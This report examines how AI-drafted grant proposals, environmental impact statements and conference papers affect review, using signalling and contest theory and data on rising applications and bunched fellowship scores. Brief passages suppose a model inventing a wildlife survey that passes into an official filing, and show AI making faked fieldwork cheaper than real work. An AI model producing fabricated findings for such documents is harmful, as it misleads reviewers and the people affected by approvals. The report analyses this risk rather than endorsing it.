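# AI-Drafted Applications, Filings and Impact Assessments: Effects on Grant Review, Environmental Review and Peer Review

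## How approval from written documents works

Many public decisions depend on a document that one party writes and another reads. A scientist who wants money sends a research proposal. A company that wants to run a power line across federal land needs a report on how the line would affect wildlife and water along its route. A computer scientist who wants to present a result sends a paper to a conference. The people who decide work mostly from the text and rarely watch the experiment or walk the route.

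AI drafting is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write all or a substantial part of a document submitted for review. Correcting the grammar of a person's text does not count. People who run reviews worry that submissions may become more alike, score better on the reviewers' criteria without describing better work, and arrive faster than anyone can read them. How serious these problems are depends on what the review is for, who does the reading, and whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards.

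### A grant application

A funder first publishes a call that states what it will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge applications. Applicants respond with a written case covering the idea, methods, team and costs.

The next step varies by funder. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils, is a fairly typical example. According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, for most of what it calls applicant-led calls, it first sends each application to experts in Britain and abroad. They assess it against published criteria, usually without comparing it with other applications in the competition. The applicant can then respond to their comments. Next, a panel considers the application, the reviews and the response, and agrees on a score. For most targeted calls, panel members do all the assessment themselves.

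An application's score determines its priority for funding. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers where it can. The top tier has priority and the bottom tier gets nothing. The middle tier holds applications that are good enough to fund but that the remaining budget may not cover, and UKRI chooses among them with tools that include random selection. Where tiers are impractical, it ranks all applications by score and funds them in order until the budget runs out. Its decisions are final. A small difference in panel scores can therefore decide which of two sound proposals is funded.

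### An environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress enacted in 1969, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own projects and of their decisions to permit or fund other people's. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

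An agency's central duty under NEPA is to take a "hard look" at the effects of an action and to consider alternatives. NEPA does not dictate what the agency must then decide. An agency may conclude that a dam will wipe out a fish run and approve it anyway, so long as it has properly examined the harm and no other law, such as the Endangered Species Act, forbids the dam. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court as saying that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." Because NEPA itself can compel only an adequate analysis, it does little if the analysis is hollow.

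NEPA has three levels of review, and most actions never get a long document. The table gives the page limits and deadlines in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code as of March 2026, along with the Congressional Research Service's estimates of how often agencies have used each level.

| Level | When it applies | Page limit, without citations and appendices | Deadline | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
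| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect | None | None | 95% or more |
| Environmental assessment | A significant effect is unlikely, or the agency does not know | 75 | 1 year | About 4% |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 150, or 300 for extraordinary complexity | 2 years | 1% or less |

Agencies can extend the deadlines. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Expertise in NEPA Environmental Reviews for Clean Energy Projects*, Sameera Horawalavithana, a data scientist who works on AI tools for these reviews, said that a full statement for a renewable energy project typically takes two and a half to four years, while a categorical exclusion takes between a few weeks and six months. The time involved gives people who prepare these documents a reason to want help with the writing.

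When a project needs the full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent, which must invite the public to comment on alternatives and likely impacts and to send in relevant studies. The U.S. Code requires agencies to set up procedures that let a project's sponsor, meaning the company or body that wants the approval, prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. Sponsors often hire a consulting firm to do this. The agency must evaluate the result independently and take responsibility for its contents. An official who checks a pipeline's impact statement may well be reading text that the pipeline company paid for, and so is in much the same position as a grant reviewer.

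Agencies commonly publish a draft, collect comments, revise it and issue a final version before making a formal decision. They can also reuse the document for later projects. The official flowchart in the Council on Environmental Quality's *The NEPA Process* (2026) has agencies first check whether they can rely on an existing assessment or statement. For a "programmatic" document, which covers a whole family of related actions, the Code as of March 2026 let agencies reuse the analysis for five years without reviewing it again, unless substantial new circumstances arose. An error in one document can therefore affect several decisions.

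The last check is a lawsuit, which is also a review of documents. In a NEPA case, the judge reads the agency's record, usually accepts its factual findings, and asks whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, without redoing the science. Plaintiffs have historically challenged fewer than 1% of actions under NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service, but most NEPA actions are small. Among projects that went through a full impact statement, nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects ended up in court, according to a Resources for the Future study cited in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

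Congress has just made this check much weaker. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, cuts the time to sue over a review from as much as six years to 150 days. For projects whose public comment period falls after the signing, a plaintiff must have raised the issue during that period. Courts ordinarily canceled a project's approval when they found its review faulty. Now they can only send the review back for correction, and the project may go ahead in the meantime. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures.

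Supporters wanted to end long delays. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute count in which agencies won 71% of appeals-court challenges to energy projects, but the litigation still delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that House Democratic leaders said the bill "guts" NEPA. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the bill as introduced, argued more specifically that agencies would have every reason to put minimal effort into a review that cannot endanger the project. He also conceded that the change is smaller than it seems, because courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over bad paperwork when the agency usually fixes the document and reaches the same result.

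The comment rule may matter more for AI drafting than the shorter deadline does. If a model invents a bird survey, the consultant leaves it in, and no commenter objects in time, nobody can later base a NEPA lawsuit on it. The agency's staff and whoever reads the draft during the comment period therefore have to catch such errors.

### A conference paper

In computer science, hiring committees give a paper at a selective conference about as much weight as a journal article gets in other fields. Authors submit a finished paper by a fixed deadline. The organisers assign it to a few reviewers, typically volunteers who write papers for the same conferences, and often hide the authors' names from them. Each reviewer writes comments and gives a score. At many conferences the authors can reply, after which the reviewers discuss the paper and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. The programme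 chairs then decide which papers to accept. Authors whose papers are rejected usually revise them and submit them to the next conference, where new volunteers review them from the start.

A paper gives reviewers more to check than a grant proposal does, because it reports work already done rather than work planned. Reviewers can follow a proof line by line, but few have time to rerun an experiment, and they accept the reported numbers for most empirical results.

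### What a reviewer can check from the page

A careful reader can check at their desk whether the document answers every question in the call or the rule, whether its figures agree across chapters, whether the method fits the problem, and whether the budget fits the method. They can also look up whether a cited study exists, but this takes time and people skip it.

The reader has to take other things on trust. An impact statement may report that a biologist surveyed a wetland in May and found no rare frogs, but the reader cannot tell from the page whether the biologist went or looked in the right places. A grant panel cannot tell from an application whether the applicant is competent to run the experiment or intends to run it as described. Some systems partly remedy this. UKRI holds interviews for some awards, and NEPA requires agencies to consult other agencies with relevant expertise. Neighbours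 who comment on a draft may also know the wetland better than the consultant does. But when an agency decides which level of review an action needs, the U.S. Code allows it to use any reliable data source and does not require new research unless that research is essential to the choice and the cost and delay are reasonable.

Reviewers treat certain features of the text as signals of things they cannot see. A proposal that anticipates the awkward step in a protocol suggests that its author has done the protocol before. An impact statement that discusses one particular culvert suggests that somebody visited the site. Scores on formal criteria work in a similar way. A mark for "clarity of the research plan" is a measurable proxy for good research, which is what the funder wants. These inferences were never very reliable. They worked to the extent that a convincing document was hard to write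 without the knowledge behind it, and language models make such documents easier to write.

### AI drafting in late 2026

People use language models on these documents in very different ways. An applicant writing in a second language might ask a model only to fix the grammar, leaving the content unchanged. Another might paste in rough notes and get back a finished section, or ask for a draft of the whole document and then edit it. A consultant might give a model the field data from a site and have it write the wildlife chapter, but the model could produce a chapter that reads much the same without the data.

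The most automated drafting uses AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps. They can search the web, read documents, run code and call on outside services. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), summarises a *Nature* comment on what agents mean for grants by Geraint Rees of University College London and RoRI's James Wilsdon. An agent can use a researcher's publications, the funder's criteria and earlier successful proposals to generate ideas and even complete applications, in a tiny fraction of the time this used to take. An agent with access to the funder's website could also submit the application. The researcher might then contribute a good idea and a day of checking, or little more than a name.

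The reviewer usually cannot tell which, and the funder cannot work it out from the number of applications it receives. Rees and Wilsdon think AI accounts for a significant part of the recent growth in applications. They infer this largely because the increase began soon after ChatGPT launched, and they accept that other causes may have contributed.

### Competitive and threshold review

Grants and selective conferences use competitive review, which ranks submissions against each other for a limited number of awards or places. Environmental review, licensing and certification use threshold review, which asks whether a submission meets a standard. For example, a company can't fail a NEPA review just because another company wrote a better impact statement. Some systems mix the two. At UKRI, outside experts judge each application on its own, and a panel then ranks them. Innovate UK, the part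 of UKRI that funds businesses, may spread its money across a portfolio of projects, but every winner must meet a quality threshold.

AI drafting affects each kind of review differently. In grant review, it can make applications harder to rank. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20. In the past, perhaps 40 would have been badly written, and the panel could have set most of those aside quickly. If a model improves the writing in all 100, the scores bunch together near the top of the scale, and smaller differences decide who wins. This can happen even if every application is better than before, because a ranking depends on the gaps between submissions. RoRI reports Rees and Wilsdon's fear that funders will make largely arbitrary choices.

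This does not necessarily make the panel's choices worse. Some of those 40 badly written applications may have contained good science, and such applications now get a fairer reading. The panel has lost useful information if clear writing used to go along with good research, but much less if it mostly reflected a native command of English or a university with a large grants office.

The main danger in threshold review is false assurance. A model can produce a document with every required heading, a reasonable tone and a plausible paragraph on each topic, and an official with a deadline may approve it although nobody did the fieldwork. The official has no stronger rival submission to compare it with, which might have raised suspicion. One bad approval can let an applicant drain a wetland, no matter how many others use AI. But an honest applicant who uses a model to find gaps and explain the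 data more clearly improves the review without putting other applicants at a disadvantage, which is rarely possible in a contest for 20 awards.

Mistakes in grant review and environmental review also harm different people. If a grant panel picks the wrong proposal, the main losses are the deserving applicant's funding and the research it would have supported. The harm from accepting an impact statement with little substance falls on people and places outside the transaction, and under the December 2026 law the builders may keep working while the agency corrects the document.

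## What theory predicts when writing becomes cheap

Astronomers and psychologists who led grant applications to US federal agencies spent an average of 116 hours on each one, according to a survey cited in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2024). This work is a burden on scientists, but it may also keep people with poor projects from applying. Two economic theories, signalling theory and contest theory, help predict what happens when AI removes much of it. A third idea, Goodhart's law, concerns the criteria that reviewers score.

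### Effort as a signal

The economist Michael Spence set out the signalling model in 1973, with education as his example. In the model, employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. Employers can then use the degree to identify able people, even if the course taught them nothing useful. This works only if the effort of earning a degree outweighs the benefit that less able people could expect from being taken for able, but is worth it for able people.

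The same logic applies to grants. Imagine a funder with 10 awards, each worth 100 to the winner. Thirty strong applicants can each write a passable proposal at a cost of 10. Seventy weak applicants, whose projects are poor, would each have to spend 40 to make theirs look passable. Reviewers see only the text and cannot tell one passable proposal from another, so they effectively pick among them at random.

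If only strong applicants apply, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth about 33 and costs 10. A weak applicant who joined them would be one of 31 and would face a cost of 40 for an expected value of about 32, so weak applicants stay out. All 10 awards go to strong applicants, even though the reviewers have not distinguished strong applications from weak ones.

If AI cuts the cost of writing a proposal to 2 for strong applicants and 5 for weak ones, all 100 people apply, because a 10% chance of winning 100 is worth 10, more than either cost. Only about 3 of the 10 awards then go to strong applicants. The total spent on writing rises from 300 to 410, even though each proposal costs far less.

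That rise depends on the numbers chosen. If the costs had fallen to 1 and 2, the total would have been 170, with the same damage to selection. A small fall may also have no effect at first, because weak applicants stay out until their cost drops to about 32. They then enter gradually, and all of them apply once it reaches 10.

The example assumes the standard for a passable proposal is fixed, but strong applicants can respond to imitation by writing better ones. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models that response and finds that AI can leave strong applicants putting more into their proposals than before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose recognition as a strong applicant is worth 100 hours of work, and each unit of quality in a document takes a weak applicant 4 hours and a strong one 1. The strong applicant must produce 25 units, which takes 25 hours,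 before the weak one no longer gains by imitating. If AI cuts the time per unit to 1 hour for the weak applicant and half an hour for the strong one, the strong applicant must produce 100 units and work 50 hours, twice as long as before, for reviewers to tell the two apart.

When standing out takes more effort than it is worth, strong applicants may stop trying, and everyone submits much the same thing. In Vaccari's model, one remedy is for employers to use evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, although they can run only so many of those. The model assumes the document has no value in itself, which fits a cover letter better than a research plan.

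### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested signalling on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, roughly halfway through this period, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that wrote the letter in one click.

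Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer seemed to have read the job post, and these counted double. The other four covered things like clear English and relevant experience. Near-copies of the same person's other letters got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert also used the site's click records to measure effort roughly, by the time between opening the job post and applying.

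Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better helped a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, the figure was about $15. Other results also fit signalling. In the early period, a given freelancer wrote better letters when she spent longer on them, and among freelancers who were hired, those with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the letter's grade no longer predicted the rating. Among letters from the site's AI tool, more time went with lower grades.

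Before ChatGPT, employers had been paying for tailoring, while good English and the other general criteria had no detectable effect on demand. Afterwards, the letters' grades varied more, so employers could still tell letters apart but had less reason to care about the differences.

Galdin and Silbert estimated a model on data from before ChatGPT, then simulated a market in which letters carried no signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but they were no worse off because they paid lower wages. Nobody observed this change in hiring in the real market, where letters kept more than half their value to employers. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from effort and bids, with no separate test of skill.

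These results do not apply directly to grants. The average freelancer spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter, so the letter showed little beyond the effort behind it, whereas a grant proposal contains a plan that an expert can examine. Galdin and Silbert also had ratings only for freelancers who were hired. The job completion rate in the later period was 99% of its earlier level, which is evidence against a large decline in the quality of the people hired. AI may have hidden a decline by helping weaker coders finish the work, but the study cannot show whether it did.

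Other research on hiring mostly agrees that letters have become less informative. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and, as Vaccari notes, found that employers began to rely more on work histories. In experiments summarised by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. Abbas Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, ran two field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most. Those applicants did not get more interviews, because the gains were mainly in standard passages that matter little to employers.

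### Who enters the contest

On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Many things could have contributed, but contest theory predicts such a rise when the cost of applying falls. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, a researcher applies if the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the grant at least equals the cost of applying, so the weakest applicant's chance equals the cost divided by the value. For the weak applicants in the example above, AI lowers the chance they need from 40% to 5%.

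Adda and Ottaviani's main result is that noise in reviewers' judgements encourages weaker researchers to apply, because merit has less influence on who wins when reviewers are erratic. They tested this using a 2014 change in how the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's largest research funder, divided its budget among fields. They measured noise from the grades that reviewers gave at a different funder, the Research Council of Norway. A field with one standard deviation more noise gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications. The reform predates ChatGPT, so it supports the general mechanism but isn't direct evidence about AI. But if AI makes proposals easier to write and harder to tell apart, both effects encourage more researchers to apply.

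A surge in applications can then make reviewing worse. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out that authors have a private sense of how good their work is and partly reveal it by where they submit. Journals rely on this self-sorting. They also don't pay reviewers, so they can't raise wages when reviewers run short. According to Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), Bergstrom and Gross's model shows that peer review can collapse if reviewers make more errors as submissions rise. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* (2026), the political scientist Kevin Munger concludes that if review has become a lottery, applicants should enter as many times as possible.

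The example allowed each applicant only one ticket. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (2011) uses the term Scientist's Dilemma for what happens without that limit. Each researcher does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, though all would be better off if everyone submitted fewer. Suppose the applicants in the example have AI, can submit without limit and can win more than once. The strong would keep writing until there were nearly 500 proposals. Each proposal would be worth only about 2, so the weak, who spend 5 on each, would drop out. The strong would again win everything, but would spend almost the full 1,000 that the awards are worth.

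The embarrassment of rejection is one thing that discourages people from applying, and Adda and Ottaviani note that their model can include it. If a rejection hurts as much as losing 10, only about 43 of the 70 weak applicants would apply after AI, even with one proposal each.

Grant competitions can waste a large amount of research effort even without AI. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, count the time spent on proposals as lost science. They assume that good ideas are easier to write up than poor ones, and that researchers keep improving a proposal until more effort is no longer worthwhile. In their model, when a funder makes few awards, the lost science can be about as valuable as the science it supports. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, the competition can do science more harm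 than good. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numerical inputs for illustration, so the sizes of these losses are not estimates for any real funder.

Their model has a surprising implication for AI. In its simplest version, reviewers rank proposals perfectly and researchers care only about the science. The effort that a winner with an idea of value v wastes is then worth:

v* × g(v) / g(v*)

v* is the value of the weakest idea that wins, and g is how hard it is to write up an idea of a given value. The waste depends only on the ratio between the two difficulties. If AI makes every proposal half as hard to write, the ratio and the waste stay the same, because everyone writes a stronger proposal. If AI helps most with poor ideas, the ratio moves towards 1 and winners waste more.

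Gross and Bergstrom give an anecdote that fits this logic. In 2014 Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them. AI may save time where a passable proposal is enough, but much less where further improvements keep raising the odds of funding. Erratic reviewing attracts more applicants, but it helps a little by giving the best of them less reason to perfect every sentence. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), which models peer review as a contest among authors, likewise finds that polish has less influence when reviewers make little effort.

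### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In grant review, the measures are proxies such as preliminary data or a detailed work plan. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) draws on almost four decades as an applicant and evaluator to argue that researchers have learned to produce whatever reviewers score. He notes that some consultants advertise a 65% success rate in the EIC Accelerator, an EU scheme for start-ups, which is about three times the average. The consultants report these figures themselves and may choose promising clients, but applicants evidently pay for documents that score better.

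The law predicts damage but not its size. According to *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), the damage in hiring depends on how much people differ in their ability to improve their scores. The ranking stays the same if AI adds 10 points to everyone's score, but it becomes less accurate if AI adds 30 points for some people and nothing for others, for reasons unrelated to their work.

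Suppose the quality of applicants' projects has a standard deviation of 10 points, and their skill at pleasing reviewers varies independently with a standard deviation of 5. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. If AI raises the standard deviation of that skill to 20 points, quality accounts for only 20%. Qian and Yu prove that, as this spread grows without limit, the best possible hiring rule approaches one based only on applicants' records, not on what they write. When the spread is large but finite, they recommend hiring people with the strongest records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding written submission.

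AI could also narrow the spread in writing skill by giving everyone help that only consultants' clients used to have. If the standard deviation of that skill fell from 5 points to 2, quality would account for 96% of the variance, and scores would reflect quality better than before. Qian and Yu's proof also assumes that skill at improving a report is unrelated to hidden quality. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which may not fit this assumption.

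Goodhart's law also applies to environmental review, but contest theory is of little use there because the number of permits isn't fixed. A permit is usually worth so much that the cost of paperwork deters few developers. The cost of faking the work compared with the cost of doing it matters more. Suppose a wetland survey costs 30 and writing it up costs 10, while inventing a convincing survey takes 35 worth of an expert's time. A consultant who counts the risk of getting caught as a cost of 10 will do the survey, since the honest report costs 40 and the fake one 45. If AI cuts the cost of writing up and the cost of inventing to 2 each, the honest report costs 32 and the fake one, including the risk, costs 12, so the same consultant would save 20 by faking it.

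### What else reviewers know

In the original example, reviewers had only the text. Suppose they also have a separate check, such as an interview or a look at earlier work, and choose at random among the applicants who pass. The table shows the results for a fairly good check and a slightly better one.

| Situation | Applicants | Awards to strong applicants | Total writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
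| Before AI, text only | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| With AI, text only | 100 | About 3 | 410 |
| With AI, and a check that 80% of strong and 20% of weak applicants pass | 100 | About 6 | 410 |
| With AI, and a check that 90% of strong and 10% of weak applicants pass | 30 | 10 | 60 |

With the first check, a weak applicant still has about a 5.3% chance of winning, just enough to justify the cost of 5. With the better check, that chance falls below 4%, so weak applicants don't apply. The funder then gets the same winners as before AI for a fifth of the writing cost. This is Adda and Ottaviani's result in reverse, since less noise means fewer applications. The comparison assumes that weak applicants know they are weak and know how good the check is, and it leaves out the funder's cost of checking.

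Checking is a serious problem because it takes time that reviewers don't have. In Kuhle's model, readers with limited attention ignore a paper, check it or trust it, depending on the author's reputation for being right. Suppose a correct result is worth 1, an incorrect one does damage of 2, and a check takes attention worth 0.2. Readers then ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and check everyone in between. As writing gets easier and more papers compete for readers, the attention each check takes becomes more valuable. When it is worth 0.5, readers check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. When it reaches two-thirds, they check nobody and go entirely by reputation. Readers will consider unknown authors' papers again only if AI reduces the work of checking by a larger proportion than the work of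 writing.

Reputation is also an imperfect guide to ability. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, warn that a strong record partly reflects earlier funding. They cite a study of Dutch researchers whose applications scored just above or just below the cutoff for a grant. Over the next eight years, those who had won the grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who had narrowly missed it. The study did not find that research done with the first grant explained the difference. A panel that responds to AI by relying on track records may therefore reward applicants for having won before.

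### Was costly writing a good screen?

So far the example has assumed that the people who write proposals easily are the people with good projects, which is doubtful. A proposal may cost someone 40 because the project is poor, but also because she teaches all week, has no grants office to help her or is writing in her third language.

In a variation on the example, AI harms selection only if people who found writing easy had better projects than average. Suppose 30 of the 100 potential applicants are still strong, but only some of them are among the 30 who find writing easy. Before AI, only those who find writing easy apply. If 15 of them are strong, strong applicants win about 5 of the 10 awards. If only 6 are strong, they win about 2. With AI, all 100 apply, and strong applicants win about 3 awards in either case. AI makes no difference if 9 of the 30 are strong, which is the number to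 expect if ease of writing is unrelated to project strength.

Some evidence suggests that help with writing can improve selection. In a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues, described in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), applicants who got writing help were hired more often and at higher pay, and their employers seemed no less satisfied with them. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this contradicts the signalling account in a similar setting. However, the assistance was not generative, so it was closer to language correction than to AI drafting. The two studies may be compatible, since clearer English can help employers see an applicant's abilities, while automatic tailoring hides who bothered to read the job post.

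The evidence on grants is thinner. Müller expects AI to lower language barriers but worries it will also make proposals more alike. Munger thinks long written proposals judged by committees were a terrible way to allocate money even before AI. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) reports that a German funding line that held a lottery before peer review had a higher share of women and lower estimated costs, but this does not isolate the effect of writing. The effort of writing probably kept out both some people with no real project and able people with little time or help. None of these sources measures which group was larger.

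### What data could refute

All these accounts are compatible with a rise in applications, so application counts alone are not enough to choose between them. The table lists predictions that data could contradict.

| Account | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Scores based on text predict later results less well than before AI | Scores predict results as well as they used to |
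| Contest entry | Applications rise most where writing was costly relative to the award and reviewers disagree most | Applications stay flat as costs fall, or rise just as much where writing was already cheap |
| Competition over quality | Strong applicants spend as much effort as before, or more | Their hours fall and stay low |
| Goodhart's law | Scores rise faster than the quality of the work, especially on criteria that text alone can satisfy | Quality rises in step with scores |
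| Writing as a poor screen | Newcomers who lacked time, help or fluent English do as well as others once funded | They do clearly worse |

Most of these tests require measuring how good the work turned out to be. Funders can usually do that only for the projects they pay for, and often only years later. Comparing winners alone can mislead, because a panel that funds a badly written proposal has probably seen other strengths in it. Funding a few proposals at random from across the range of scores would allow a fairer comparison, but the funder would have to back some that its reviewers ranked low.

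## Application counts and review scores at research funders

Rees and Wilsdon collected application counts from 12 funders that work with the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). RoRI reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same funders, applications grew by about 34% between 2024 and 2025.

The funders are the EU and organisations in Australia, Belgium, Canada, China, Spain and the UK, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Over the three years, applications rose by 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and by 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie (MSCA) fellowships, which pay researchers with a PhD to work abroad. Applicants to both schemes could use ChatGPT, so AI alone can't explain why one grew ten times as fast as the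 other.

Applications to several other European funders rose too. Naddaf (2025), in *Is academic research becoming too competitive?*, reported that early-career applications to the German Research Foundation, the country's largest independent research funder, were up 20% in the first eight months of 2025. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, received at least 20% more postdoctoral applications than a year earlier. Applications to the Swedish Research Council also rose significantly over three years, but there was no major change at the Research Council of Norway.

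Naddaf cited a report that applications to UKRI had almost doubled since 2017–18. UKRI has since changed its counting method to leave out ineligible applications to Innovate UK and separate programmes it runs for other bodies. On the new basis, UKRI's *Statistical Publication* shows a 35% rise in applications between 2019–20 and 2025–26, from 17,925 to 24,172. The number of lead organisations rose by 51%, so the average number of applications per organisation fell from 3.5 to 3.1. Businesses applying to Innovate UK make up a large part of these totals, so the totals are a poor guide to how often individual scientists apply.

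UKRI's award rate fell from 27% in 2023–24 to 19% in 2025–26, even though it assessed 32% fewer applications in the later year. The rate fell because the number of awards dropped even more, by 53%, after UKRI paused some calls and committed less money up front.

### AI agents and the 2026 counts

Rees and Wilsdon expect AI agents to make the number of applications grow even faster. At a June 2026 seminar covered in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees said "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero". Wilsdon said early data for 2026 showed growth accelerating.

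Rees also worried about agents that review proposals. He argued that if the agents that write and review proposals have learned from the same material, the system will measure how well proposals imitate what funders rewarded in the past.

The EU's research funders have published enough application counts to check the prediction about growth. The fellowship count in the table comes from the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026), and most of the European Research Council (ERC) counts come from The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

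| Scheme | Applications in latest call | Change from previous call | Change a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCA postdoctoral fellowships | 21,627 | +27% | +65% |
| ERC Starting Grants, early career | 7,710 | +60% | +22% |
| ERC Consolidator Grants, mid-career | 3,060 | Slightly down | More than +32% |
| ERC Advanced Grants, established researchers | 3,458 | +4% | +31% |
| ERC Synergy Grants, small groups | 957 | +34% | +30% |

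Growth slowed in three of the five schemes. It accelerated sharply only for Starting Grants, after the ERC let many more people apply. Wilsdon may have had other funders in mind, but these counts do not show a general acceleration.

ERC rules may have held some of the numbers down. The ERC bars some rejected applicants from reapplying for a time, so a surge in applications one year leaves more people unable to apply the next. It also allows each applicant only one proposal under its 2027 programme, unless the first was ineligible, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*. Under such a rule, AI agents can lead more researchers to apply but can't enable each of them to submit several eligible proposals.

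### Scores for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships

MSCA fellowship proposals must score at least 70% to be considered for funding. Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that the share scoring below that threshold fell from about 20% in previous years to about 5% in the latest evaluations. According to Munger, the distribution of scores was very steady from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025, with the change extreme in physics and smallest in social science.

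Applications for European postdoctoral fellowships rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025. There were roughly five proposals above the threshold for every award in 2024 and about ten in 2025. Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) reports that the success rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, and quotes a researcher whose proposal scored 90.7% but was not funded. Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that some proposals with scores as high as 97 also went unfunded.

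An influx of strong new applicants cannot easily explain the change in scores. If a fifth of proposals fell below the threshold in 2024, about 2,100 failed that year. Only about 850 failed in 2025, although the number of proposals had grown by 65%. If the 2024 applicants had all returned with proposals of the same standard, about 12% of the 2025 proposals would have failed even if all 6,700 additional ones had passed. So the kind of applicant who used to fail must have written better proposals or stayed away, or reviewers must have become more generous.

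Bulla and Mikula attribute the change to AI, which they argue has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance. AI is a plausible cause because it can supply a missing work plan or a clear answer to each criterion. But ChatGPT had been available for almost two years when the 2024 call closed, and scores had not changed. If AI is the cause, the tools must have become much better, or many more applicants must have used them, between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025.

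The European Commission also introduced a new format for its evaluation reports with the 2025 call, in which experts' assessments cover every aspect of each sub-criterion. Changing how reviewers write up their judgements could affect the scores they give. The Commission may also have brought in new reviewers, with different habits, to handle the much larger number of applicants. Both explanations, like AI use, would have to account for why physics changed more than social science.

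### Why it matters when scores bunch together

A score reflects both the quality of a proposal and noise, meaning everything that would have come out differently with another set of reviewers. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality:

reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of reviewer noise)

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points and reviewer noise has a standard deviation of 6. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so reliability is 100 / (100 + 36), or 0.74. If AI makes proposals look so similar that the standard deviation of quality visible in scores shrinks to 4 points, while the noise stays the same, reliability falls to 16 / (16 + 36), or 0.31.

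When two proposals differ in visible quality by one standard deviation, the better one gets the higher score about 88% of the time in the first case, but only about 68% in the second. In both cases, a gap of a tenth of a point between two proposals is almost meaningless. Yet *The MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 Evaluation Report* (Strupler, 2026) advises applicants that every tenth of a point makes a difference, which is true for someone near the cutoff.

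A funder could try to restore reliability from 0.31 to 0.74 by averaging the scores of more reviewers, but it would need more than six times as many if their errors are independent.

But bunching does not always reduce reliability. If reviewers used half as much of the scale, the spread of quality would fall from 10 to 5 and the noise from 6 to 3, and reliability would still be 0.74. Raising every score by the same amount would not reduce reliability either. With the spreads in the first example, an increase of about 9 points would be enough to cut the share below the threshold from 20% to 5%.

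That increase would also put nearly a fifth of proposals above 100, the maximum score, so some of the best proposals would have to bunch near the top, where the fellowship competition is decided. The MSCA figures make a loss of reliability likely, but they do not measure it. The Commission could measure it by having two separate panels score the same sample of proposals and checking how well their scores agree.

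### Other explanations for the growth

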